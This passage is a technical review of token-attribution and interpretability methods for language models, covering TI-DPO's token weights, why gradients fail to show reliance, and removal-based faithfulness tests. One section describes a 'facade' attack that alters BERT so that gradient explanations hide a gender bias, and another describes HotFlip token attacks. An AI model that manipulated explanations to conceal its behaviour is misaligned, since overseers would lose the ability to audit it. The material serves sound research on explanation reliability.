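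Neither reading fits the weights that Yang and colleagues report. Their median token weights for six benchmarks range from 0.28 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.75 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and IFEval, which tests whether they follow instructions. If both parts add up to 1, half the tokens in a text of ordinary length cannot have weights this large. With the Gaussian as printed, a median of 0.75 would require half the tokens to each have at least 64% of the gradient score. Min–max rescaling could produce such medians, but the third version of the paper no longer includes it. The paper therefore doesn't fully specify the scale of the reported weights, which matters because Yang and colleagues use the same medians for their correlation across tasks.

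The released code doesn't settle the question, because its default settings differ from the paper's. In gracefulning's GitHub repository, *Token-importance Direct Preference Optimization (TIDPO)*, the strength of the token importance is 0.2 instead of 0.7, the Gaussian is half as wide, $\beta$ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the triplet loss has a tenth of the paper's weight. The loss also includes a correction term that the paper's formula omits, taken from an earlier method called TDPO. According to the documentation, these defaults are suitable for quick checks, and matching the paper's results usually takes a search over several settings, including the two that shape the token weights.

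### The headache example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the weights with three responses to "I have a headache, what should I do?" In the preferred response, "promptly" has a weight of 1.00, "seek" 0.93, "avoid" 0.92 and "medical" 0.87, while "that" has 0.02 and "is" 0.03. The rejected response is "Don't worry, you can just take some painkillers casually, it should be fine." Its highest weights are 1.00 for "casually", 0.97 for "fine" and 0.91 for "painkillers", and most of its other words are below 0.1. The anchor, an intermediate response, recommends rest and seeing a doctor if the symptoms get worse. Its weights include 0.95 for "doctor" and 0.90 for "consult".

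Yang and colleagues describe the high weights as a spotlight on the words that most influence human judgements, and they attribute the weight of "casually" to its potential to mislead users into unsafe self-medication. The weights look right, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is evidence of plausibility. The highlighted words convince a person who knows which response is better, but nobody removed or replaced "promptly" to see whether the model's output would change.

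The example is also a weak test of the weights. Because an L1 norm is never negative, Yang and colleagues can interpret a high weight as marking safety in the preferred response and danger in the rejected one, and almost any content word would fit one of these descriptions. Their other two examples, about debt and a programming error, follow the same pattern, with high weights on phrases such as "certified advisor" and "validate parameters".

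The reported weights cannot come directly from the formula in the third version. "That" is almost exactly in the middle of the preferred response, so the printed Gaussian alone would give it a weight of nearly 0.3, but its reported weight is 0.02. And because the gradient scores add up to 1, the weights of any two tokens could total at most 1.3, but those of "promptly" and "seek" total 1.93. Two of the responses have a top weight of exactly 1.00, which suggests min–max rescaling. But the highest weight that Yang and colleagues cite for the intermediate response is 0.95, and rescaling within that response would have made its highest weight 1.

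### What happens without the gradient

TI-DPO does well as a training method. Averaged over six benchmarks and three models, it scores 62.3, compared with 57.7 for DPO, 61.1 for TIS-DPO and 62.1 for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. TI-DPO also lost less accuracy than DPO when Yang and colleagues corrupted 40% of the preference labels (4.7 points versus 9.2).

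The TI-DPO paper tested which parts of the method are responsible by retraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one part changed at a time and scoring it in six categories. The last column below is the average of all six.

| Version | Math | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 77.7 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| Random weights | 77.8 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Uniform weights | 78.2 | 58.0 | 56.6 |
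| No triplet loss | 79.0 | 60.5 | 58.3 |
| No Gaussian | 79.7 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Full method | 80.7 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The version without the Gaussian takes its weights from gradient scores alone. On average, it scores 1.9 points higher than the version with uniform weights and 3.3 points higher than the one with random weights. This is the paper's best evidence that the gradient contributes something, since random weights also favoured some tokens over others but did worse than uniform weights. The comparison with uniform weights may not be fair, however, if the weights differed in average size. For example, if the uniform weights were all 1 and the gradient weights averaged 0.01, the two versions also differed in the overall strength of the loss.

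This table has no version that uses only the Gaussian, but a separate test of $\lambda$ includes one. The weights use only the Gaussian at $\lambda=0$ and only the gradient at $\lambda=1$. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| $\lambda=0$ (Gaussian only) | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| $\lambda=0.1$ | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| $\lambda=0.3$ | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 80.8 | 82.0 |
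| $\lambda=0.7$ | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| $\lambda=0.9$ | 80.6 | 81.5 |
| $\lambda=1$ (gradient only) | 80.2 | 81.0 |

The DPO scores come from the main results for the 3-billion-parameter model. This test appears to use the same model, because TI-DPO's main scores for that model (81.0 and 82.0) nearly match the test's scores at $\lambda=0.7$.

A Gaussian curve that is the same for every text of a given length does almost as well as the gradient. It scores 0.4 points lower on GSM8K, or about five of the 1,319 test questions, and 0.2 points lower on IFEval. Yang and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs, and gracefulning warns that results can differ even with a fixed random seed. The Gaussian alone achieves 40% of the full method's improvement over DPO on GSM8K and about 70% on IFEval, though some of that may be due to the triplet loss, if those runs included it.

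The mixtures do better than either part alone, which supports combining them. But the scale of the weights could affect this comparison too. With the Gaussian as printed, moving $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 would shrink the mean weight in a 100-token response from 0.60 to 0.01. Multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect on the weighted DPO loss as multiplying $\beta$ by that constant, so the table would mix the effect of the gradient with that of a very different $\beta$.

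### From a training gain to reliance

A higher benchmark score shows that a set of weights was useful in training, but the weights could be useful for reasons unrelated to which tokens the model relied on. The Gaussian results are a clear case, because the Gaussian curve is based only on position and contains no information about the model.

Normalisation is another possible reason. In DPO, a longer response contributes more terms to the sum, so its length affects the size of the update. Weights that add up to 1 remove this effect by turning the sum into an average. Equal weights, such as 0.01 for each token in a 100-token response, would do the same.

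Even if the gradient scores clearly improved training, they might not show which tokens the model relies on. Suppose the scores tended to be high for rare, specific words such as "self-medicating" and low for common ones such as "that". Training would then concentrate on the words that carry most of the content, and the model might improve. Weights based only on word frequency could bring the same benefit, though they don't measure what the model relied on. A comparison with random weights cannot rule out this explanation, because random weights ignore word frequency too. A more informative comparison would swap the scores among words of similar frequency and position, and check whether the gain disappeared.

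A method could also have faithful scores and gain nothing from using them as training weights. Jiang and colleagues found that deleting "and" could change a model's most probable next token. A faithful score for that prediction would be high for "and", but giving "and" more weight in training would probably do little to make answers safer or more accurate.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, but it has the same gap. They prove that the best model under TI-DPO has a higher expected reward than the best model under DPO, given the same limit on how far training may move the model from its starting point. The proof divides the tokens into a few critical ones, which alone determine the reward, and many others. DPO uses part of the permitted change on the others, while TI-DPO can use nearly all of it on the critical ones. This requires the non-critical tokens to have weights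 close to zero. The proof assumes they do, on the ground that their gradient scores are low, but it would need testing whether gradient scores pick out the right tokens. With the printed Gaussian, the assumption of near-zero weights also fails for any non-critical token near the middle of the text, whose weight is about 0.3 or more.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use the weights to find the source of a bias. If TI-DPO reinforces a stereotype in the training data, they argue, the biased tokens, such as certain pronouns, will receive high weights. They offer reasoning for this but no experiment. This use depends directly on the scores being faithful. Even if the scores were useful for training, unfaithful scores could give a low weight to a pronoun that drives the biased behaviour, and a developer who trusted the weights would look in the wrong place.

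## Why a large gradient need not mean reliance

A gradient can be zero at a token that a model relies on, which would make that token count for too little in TI-DPO training. It can also be large at a token that the model does not rely on, which would make that token count for too much. Both errors can occur even in functions with one or two inputs.

### Saturation

A function saturates when it stops responding to further increases in its input. An example is

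$$f(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. But setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

A language model's probabilities can behave the same way. If a prompt contains plenty of evidence for "Paris" and the model gives that token a probability of 0.999, slightly weakening the evidence will hardly change that probability, but deleting the evidence might change the answer.

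Integrated gradients recover the missing effect. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. But a baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, and a baseline of 1 gives 0, because the function is flat between 1 and 2. Each score correctly describes the change from its own baseline, so the person using the method has to decide which comparison matters.

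*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) counts a similar case as a failure of integrated gradients. The function is $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-2)$, with input (0, 0) and baseline (−1, −1). The output is 0 along the whole path, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ both score 0, although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. The zeros are right for a comparison with this baseline, since the output is the same at both ends of the path. They would mislead only someone who wanted to know what happens when $x_1$ increases.

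### Redundancy

Suppose a prompt mentions a fact twice, and either mention is enough for the model. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the corresponding mention is present and 0 when it is absent:

$$f(a,b)=1-(1-a)(1-b)$$

The gradient with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $1-a$, so both are 0 when both mentions are present. Deleting either mention alone also leaves the output unchanged, but deleting both lowers it from 1 to 0.

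The zeros are therefore correct for single deletions, even though the model needed one of the two mentions. Deleting tokens two at a time would reveal this dependence, but a 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs, and deleting pairs can still miss it when a fact appears three times.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give each mention a score of 0.5, which is more informative than 0. But they give the same scores for $f=(a+b)/2$, which has no redundancy, since deleting one mention halves the output. So the scores alone don't show whether one mention is a backup for the other.

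Scoring groups of inputs is a more direct solution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that group scores can represent some simple functions with a single group of correlated features that separate scores for each feature cannot. In the example, the pair would receive a score of 1. Someone still has to find the groups, and in a long prompt the second mention may paraphrase the first without sharing any words with it.

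Redundancy also makes scores hard to compare between models. When two features carry almost the same information, one model may rely on the first and an equally good model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that under these conditions no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. It proposes averaging the scores of $M$ models. The variance of the average falls as $1/M$, but the ranking is no longer complete within each group of redundant features. The average describes the models collectively, so it may be wrong about the one model whose answer a person wants to explain.

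### Discreteness

Because a slightly shifted embedding rarely matches any real token, a gradient can be large where no edit to the text has any effect. Suppose that every token's embedding is a single whole number and that

$$f(x)=\sin(2\pi x)$$

The output is 0 at every whole number, and the slope there is $2\pi$, or about 6.28. Every token has a large gradient, yet replacing one token with another never changes the output.

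This gap helps explain a disagreement about terms. Liu and colleagues call their gradient scores causal, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution* classes all gradient-based scores as associational unless further assumptions hold. It says people rarely state those assumptions. A gradient describes the effect of intervening on the embedding, but nobody can make that change by editing the text.

The gradient can still help to predict the effect of a real edit. If a token's embedding is $e$ and its replacement's is $e'$, the estimated change in the target is

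$$(e'-e)\cdot\nabla_e f$$

HotFlip, an attack on text classifiers, uses this estimate to choose replacement tokens. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) tested HotFlip on a BERT model they had trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. Replacing a single token changed the label of 31.7% of the reviews. Gradients can therefore lead to real tokens that matter, but confirming that they matter requires running the model on the edited text, because the estimate can be wrong. In the sine example, the estimated change from one token to the next is 6.28, but the true change is 0.

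### Curvature

Two tokens may be far apart in embedding space, so using the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing one with the other means extrapolating the slope over a long distance. The estimate is inaccurate to the extent that the function curves between them.

Pramanik and colleagues give an exact expression for this error. Let $g$ be the log-probability of the next token, $X$ the embeddings of the full text and $X_{\setminus R}$ the embeddings after masking a set of tokens $R$. Write $\Delta$ for the difference $X-X_{\setminus R}$. If the gradient at the masked text is used to predict how much $g$ will rise when the tokens return, the error is

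$$\big|\,g(X)-g(X_{\setminus R})-\nabla g(X_{\setminus R})\cdot\Delta\,\big|=\tfrac12\,\big|\Delta^{\top}H(\xi)\,\Delta\big|$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $g$, and $\xi$ is some point on the line between the two sets of embeddings. The result is a case of Taylor's theorem and requires $g$ to have continuous second derivatives. If the curvature stays about the same, doubling the length of a move in the same direction roughly quadruples the error.

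The redundancy function illustrates the formula. When both mentions are absent, the gradient is (1, 1), so the predicted effect of restoring both is 2. The true effect is 1, so the error is 1. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and −1 in both off-diagonal entries, so $\tfrac12|\Delta^\top H\Delta| = \tfrac12\times 2 = 1$, which matches the error.

Pramanik and colleagues also claim that the error has a minimum size whenever all the eigenvalues of the Hessian (the function's curvatures along its principal directions) are far enough from zero. The function above is a counterexample. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so by their formula, masking only $a$ should give an error of at least 0.5. But masking $a$ changes nothing, as the gradient predicts, so the error is 0. The minimum holds if all the eigenvalues have the same sign. Otherwise, curvature in different directions can cancel,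 and the gradient estimate for a particular edit may be accurate even when the function is strongly curved.

#### HETA's remedy

HETA scores input token $i$ by combining three quantities:

$$\text{score}_i=M_i\,(0.5\,S_i+0.5\,I_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted position through the model's attention layers. $S_i$ measures the size of the curvature at the token, and $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token.

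This formula treats strong curvature as a sign of importance, rather than correcting the gradient estimate by adding the missing second-order term. This approach fails in both of the earlier examples. In the saturation example, the second derivative at $x=2$ is 0, like the gradient, so only the masking term $I_i$ can detect the effect. In the redundancy example, the curvature lies entirely in the interaction between the two mentions. Pramanik and colleagues include such interactions in their theoretical definition of $S_i$, but their algorithm uses only the second derivatives within a single token's embedding, which are 0 here. Masking one mention has no effect either, so both mentions would score 0.

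HETA nevertheless did much better than plain gradients in experiments. In one, the researchers replaced individual tokens' contributions inside the model with those from a reference run and measured how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model from 2021, HETA's ranking of the tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.78 with the size of these falls, compared with 0.41 for plain gradients. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.75 and 0.40.

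Only part of the gain comes from curvature. Another test measured how often a method's top five tokens included any from the evidence for an answer, after that evidence was moved into a misleading context.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full HETA | 0.86 |
| HETA without curvature | 0.77 |
| HETA without masking | 0.73 |
| HETA without the attention term | 0.70 |
| Best competing method | 0.68 |
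| Integrated gradients | 0.52 |

Removing the curvature term hurt HETA's performance the least, and even without it, HETA beat every competitor. When Pramanik and colleagues replaced the curvature term with squared gradients, a score based on deleting tokens fell from 0.61 to 0.52, which suggests that curvature adds useful information. The replacement also nearly halved the time to process 1,000 examples, from 455 to 240 seconds.

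The size of HETA's advantage depends heavily on the measure. With GPT-J and a dataset of long-range word associations, HETA scored 10.3 and integrated gradients 1.87 on a measure that perturbs the input in proportion to the attribution scores. With the same model and dataset, they scored 0.60 and 0.52 on an older deletion measure. Tests that mask or delete tokens may also favour HETA because its attribution score already includes the effect of masking each token. Pramanik and colleagues also measure how well the attribution scores match labelled evidence, but these results are hard to interpret because they reach 5.10 when the paper's definition allows a maximum of 1.

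Liu and colleagues' Fisher Scope obtains second-order information with much less computation, using only one backward pass. It measures how strongly each embedding can shift the whole next-token distribution. In tests on recent versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, Fisher Scope and a related score for the model's confidence outperformed established gradient methods in 10 of 12 model-dataset combinations. But this curvature also describes tiny changes to the original text, so it does not remove the error for large changes.

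### Adding the same function to every logit

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that logit gradients can change arbitrarily without any change in the model's predictions. Take any function $h$ of the input and add it to every logit:

$$\tilde z_w(x)=z_w(x)+h(x),\qquad \nabla\tilde z_w=\nabla z_w+\nabla h$$

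The factor $e^{h(x)}$ cancels in the softmax, so every probability stays the same, but every logit gradient now includes $\nabla h$.

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" based on two tokens, represented by the numbers $u$ and $v$. Its logits are $z_{\text{yes}}=2u$ and $z_{\text{no}}=0$, so $v$ has no effect. Adding $10v$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but changes the gradient of the "yes" logit from (2, 0) to (2, 10). The second token now has the higher score, even though it still has no effect on the model's answer.

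The problem does not arise if adding the same amount to every logit leaves the target unchanged. This is true of probabilities, log-probabilities, log-odds, the cross-entropy loss, the difference between two logits, and a logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The first version of TI-DPO used log-probabilities, but the third uses the largest logit, so it has the problem.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an older image classifier. After the alteration, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper-left corner regardless of the class being explained, while heat maps based on probabilities did not change.

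Logit gradients can still be useful in unaltered models. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that gradient-based methods located important image regions better when they explained logits rather than probabilities. To explain why logit gradients often look sensible, Srinivas and Fleuret show that a classifier's logits also define an implicit model of what inputs from each class look like. The gradient of the "cat" logit may therefore highlight what would make an image more typical of cats, which need not be what led the classifier to choose "cat" over "dog".

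Srinivas and Fleuret tested this idea on a classifier of small photographs. Training that brought the implicit model closer to the real images made the gradients better at identifying unimportant pixels, and training that pushed it away made them worse at it. They recommend avoiding logit gradients where possible. For a language model, switching to the log-probability adds little computation, since it still takes one backward pass.

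### Manipulated gradients

Even when the logit shift doesn't affect a target, the target's gradient can change greatly while its value barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, high-frequency wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10.

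Wang and colleagues built an attack with a similar effect on real text classifiers. They trained a small network, which they called a facade, to give every answer nearly the same score while having very large gradients at chosen tokens. They then merged it with BERT so that the two networks' outputs were added. The facade barely changed BERT's predictions but dominated the merged model's gradients.

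The merged model made the same prediction as the original on 99% of film reviews. The first word had the highest score, measured by the size of gradient times input, in 8.3% of reviews with the original model and 99.5% with the merged one. With another facade, common words such as "the" and "of" had the highest score in 97.2% of reviews, up from 13.9%.

The attack could also hide bias. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons from physicians using biographies in which gender was a strong clue. The gradient scores of gender pronouns were 15% above the average token's before the merger and 56% below it afterward. This weakens Yang and colleagues' suggestion that developers could use TI-DPO's weights to find the source of a bias, at least when a developer checks a model that someone else supplied.

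The attack had little effect on integrated gradients. The first word had the highest integrated-gradients score in 2.2% of reviews before the merger and 2.8% after it. The facade's output barely changes between the baseline and the real input, so its contributions largely cancel along the path. But that share rose to 47.8% when Wang and colleagues trained BERT to have small gradients before merging it with the facade.

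BERT is small and old by current standards, but the construction is not specific to it and also worked on an LSTM, an older kind of network. Someone has to alter the model deliberately, so the construction gives little evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading gradients. Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model with several methods, including ones that run it on changed inputs without using its gradients.

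### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients can recover a saturated effect, divide credit between redundant inputs and resist some manipulation. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves that they can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model responds to changes near an input.

Three functions of one input show why. All three give 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at the real input, $x=2$.

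| Function | Integrated gradients | Gradient at 2 | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 | Output rises |
| $1-\max(0,1-x)$ | 1 | 0 | No change |
| $2x$ up to $x=1$, then $3-x$ | 1 | −1 | Output falls |

Integrated gradients gives all three a score of 1, because completeness requires the score to equal the total change from the baseline. The score therefore gives no information about how the function behaves near 2, while the plain gradient gives the right answer for all three.

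The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values from economics, also has both properties.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, as a distant baseline of zeros does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Large networks built from functions like $\max(0,x)$ meet this second condition.

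Suppose a person uses only the scores to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the input, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The test's sensitivity is its worst-case chance of recognising one behaviour, and its specificity is its worst-case chance of recognising the other. Under the two assumptions,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip correctly identifies each of the two behaviours half the time, and no test based on the scores can improve on that trade-off. If a test's worst-case rate of identifying one behaviour is 90%, its worst-case rate for the other is at most 10%.

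This is a worst-case result over all models in the set, and training might produce only models for which the scores are informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They checked whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images no method clearly beat guessing. The experiments did not include language models.

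Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient can always distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one if the change to the input is small enough. This guarantee is weak for text, because the distance between two real tokens may be much larger than that.

Asking a narrow question and running the model repeatedly is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues consider whether changing one feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$, when the output's slope never exceeds $L$. Testing $n$ random changes never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

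$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs give a detection rate of 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features.

Text is discrete, which makes the gradient less informative but also makes some questions easy to answer by changing a token and running the model again. Two runs, one for each version of the prompt, are enough to check whether the model's most probable answer changes when "12" becomes "13". Checking 50 replacements takes 51 runs, and the result holds for those 50 without any assumption about slopes, curvature or a baseline.

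## Testing scores by removing or replacing tokens

Running a model on an edited prompt shows the effect of one edit. To test a whole set of attribution scores, researchers remove the highest-scoring tokens, measure how far the probability of the output falls, and compare this with the effect of removing random tokens. If the scores show which tokens the model relies on, removing the highest-scoring tokens should usually cause the larger fall.

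DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures that many later tests adopted. Let $r$ be the $k$ highest-scoring tokens in a text $x$, and let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it reads $x$. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text without the top tokens, and $m(r)$ is the probability when the model reads only those tokens. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction suffers without the top tokens. Low sufficiency means that they support the prediction almost on their own, so despite its name, a lower sufficiency is better. Both can be negative, because removing tokens sometimes makes a model more confident.

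The results depend on $k$, so DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the falls:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\big[m(x)-m(x\setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of cutoffs (five) and $r_k$ contains the tokens up to cutoff $k$. The first term of the sum, where nothing is removed, is zero. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The perturbation curve, also called a deletion curve, plots the probability against the share of tokens removed. An insertion curve plots the probability as tokens are added back to an empty text, highest-scoring first.

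### An example with five words

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was never boring" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and only the words "never" and "boring" affect its output. Deleting "never" leaves "The film was boring" and lowers the probability to 0.10. Without "boring", the probability is 0.50, whether or not "never" remains.

An attribution method ranks "never" first, "boring" second and the other three words below them. The random rows in the table are averages over all possible rankings.

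| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, method | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Comprehensiveness, random | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sufficiency, method | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency, random | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The method beats random removal on both averages, but random removal causes the larger fall once three or four words are removed. This is because random removal sometimes takes out "never" and leaves "boring", while the method has by then removed both words, which returns the classifier's output to 0.50.

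The order of the top two words also matters. If the method ranked "boring" above "never", its average comprehensiveness would be 0.40, the same as for a random ranking, even though its top two words would still be the only two that affect the prediction. Its average sufficiency would be 0.20, still much better than for a random ranking. A ranking can therefore fail one test and pass the other, which is a good reason to report both.

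### Adapting the tests to text generation

Unlike a classifier, which has one output, a language model writes many tokens, and removing part of the prompt could change all of them. Researchers usually hold the original answer fixed and recompute its probability. Nguyen adds that a test has to recompute the quantity the scores explain. If the scores explain one next token, changes to the rest of the answer are irrelevant. Nguyen tested next-token scores this way by removing or restoring 12 positions per text. The scores' ranking beat random orders on 91% of targets under deletion and 78% under insertion.

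For long prompts, researchers often remove whole sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) overwrites prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, highest-scoring first, and records the probability of the original output after each step. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that such tests are limited because a model can often write plausible text from memory after losing the relevant sentences. For example, if a prompt includes the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and asks for the capital, deleting the sentence probably won't change the answer. This correctly shows that the model didn't need the sentence, but not whether it read the answer from the prompt when the sentence was there.

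Papers also differ on whether a high or low value of each measure is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution* treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention.

### Texts with holes

Removing words often produces text that nobody would write. A model trained only on complete sentences may become less confident because the input is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant.

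Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject the simplest version of this objection, that nobody can tell whether the strangeness of the input or the missing information caused the fall. They argue that the cause is clear for a given trained model, because the researcher replaced some tokens and the prediction changed. Their own objection is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but training does not determine how a model responds to a kind of input it never saw. Its response therefore depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights.

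They illustrate this with a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To score a word, a researcher replaces it with a special mask token and measures the change in the output. Every score therefore depends on the output for the mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training examples.

Hase and colleagues measured how much the loss of accuracy depends on the method used to remove words. They trained ten copies each of two text models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced words with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On one dataset, replacing embeddings with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token did. Deleting words lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention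 did.

A fifth method, averaging over plausible replacement words, was often more than ten points worse than the best one. This shows a weakness in using accuracy to measure how strange a text is. If "good" replaces "boring", the classifier should change its answer even though the new text may be natural.

#### Training on incomplete texts

Hase and colleagues propose showing the model incomplete texts during training. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it reduced the accuracy lost when words are removed by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

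Switching to the new kind of model also changed the test results. For each text, Hase and colleagues tried up to about 1,000 random sets of words and kept the one with the best score. After the switch, the comprehensiveness of the best sets fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points on BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, sufficiency worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. Much of the seemingly strong evidence in the standard models therefore depended on how they handled gaps.

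The same search shows how far attribution scores are from the best possible result. On SNLI with standard models, it reached a comprehensiveness of 87.4, compared with 34.0 for integrated gradients. Plain gradients did much worse than the other methods on the one dataset where Hase and colleagues report them. But their version adds up the gradient's entries, so positive and negative ones cancel, and a gradient norm could do better.

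*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar kind of training and also checks that each masked text resembles the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a set tolerance and the model's training covered those changes. Under this definition, zeroing tokens in an ordinary language model cannot show that scores are faithful, however large the resulting fall.

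### Retraining after removal

Another way to make incomplete texts familiar is to remove the tokens from the training data too and train a new model. This is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) extended it to a recursive version in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They score the tokens, mask a share of the highest-scoring ones (such as 10%), retrain the model, score the remaining tokens with the new model, and repeat. If the scores are faithful, the retrained models should do worse than models retrained on randomly masked texts.

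Computing new scores in each round accounts for redundant tokens. Suppose that most positive film reviews contain both "superb" and "10/10", and the original model uses only "superb". After the researchers mask "superb", a retrained model can learn to use "10/10" without losing accuracy. If they kept the original scores, they might conclude that "superb" never mattered. With new scores, they mask "10/10" in the next round, and accuracy falls.

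But the original model never used "10/10". The result describes a series of retrained models and the information in their dataset, so it may reveal little about the original model. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates a large set of explanations together, so it cannot test the scores for a single text. ROAR would also take a lot of compute for a large language model, since masking in steps of 10% can require ten rounds of retraining.

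Madsen and colleagues tested four kinds of scores on eight datasets, using RoBERTa and an older kind of network. They found that the scores' faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a method that passes on one model needs to be tested again on another.

### Soft removal

Top-k tests ignore the size of the scores, so two tokens with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 count equally if both are in the top $k$. Zhao and Shan therefore developed soft tests, which keep or remove each token with a probability equal to its score. Huang and Chan (2026) found a bias in these tests and proposed a correction in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*.

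A soft test needs scores $s_i$ between 0 and 1. It multiplies each embedding by 1 or 0 at random and compares the model's next-token distribution with the original one. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let $D_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Let $D_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance when each token survives with probability $s_i$, and $D_{\text{remove}}$ the distance when each survives with probability $1-s_i$. Then

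$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\;D_0-D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

Soft-NS corresponds to sufficiency and Soft-NC to comprehensiveness, and higher is better for both.

The bias arises because a method with a higher average score keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, and both can improve its result. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, plain gradients kept 21 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.087, while random scores kept 80 words and had a better Soft-NS of 0.132.

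#### Fixing the retained share

Huang and Chan's versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

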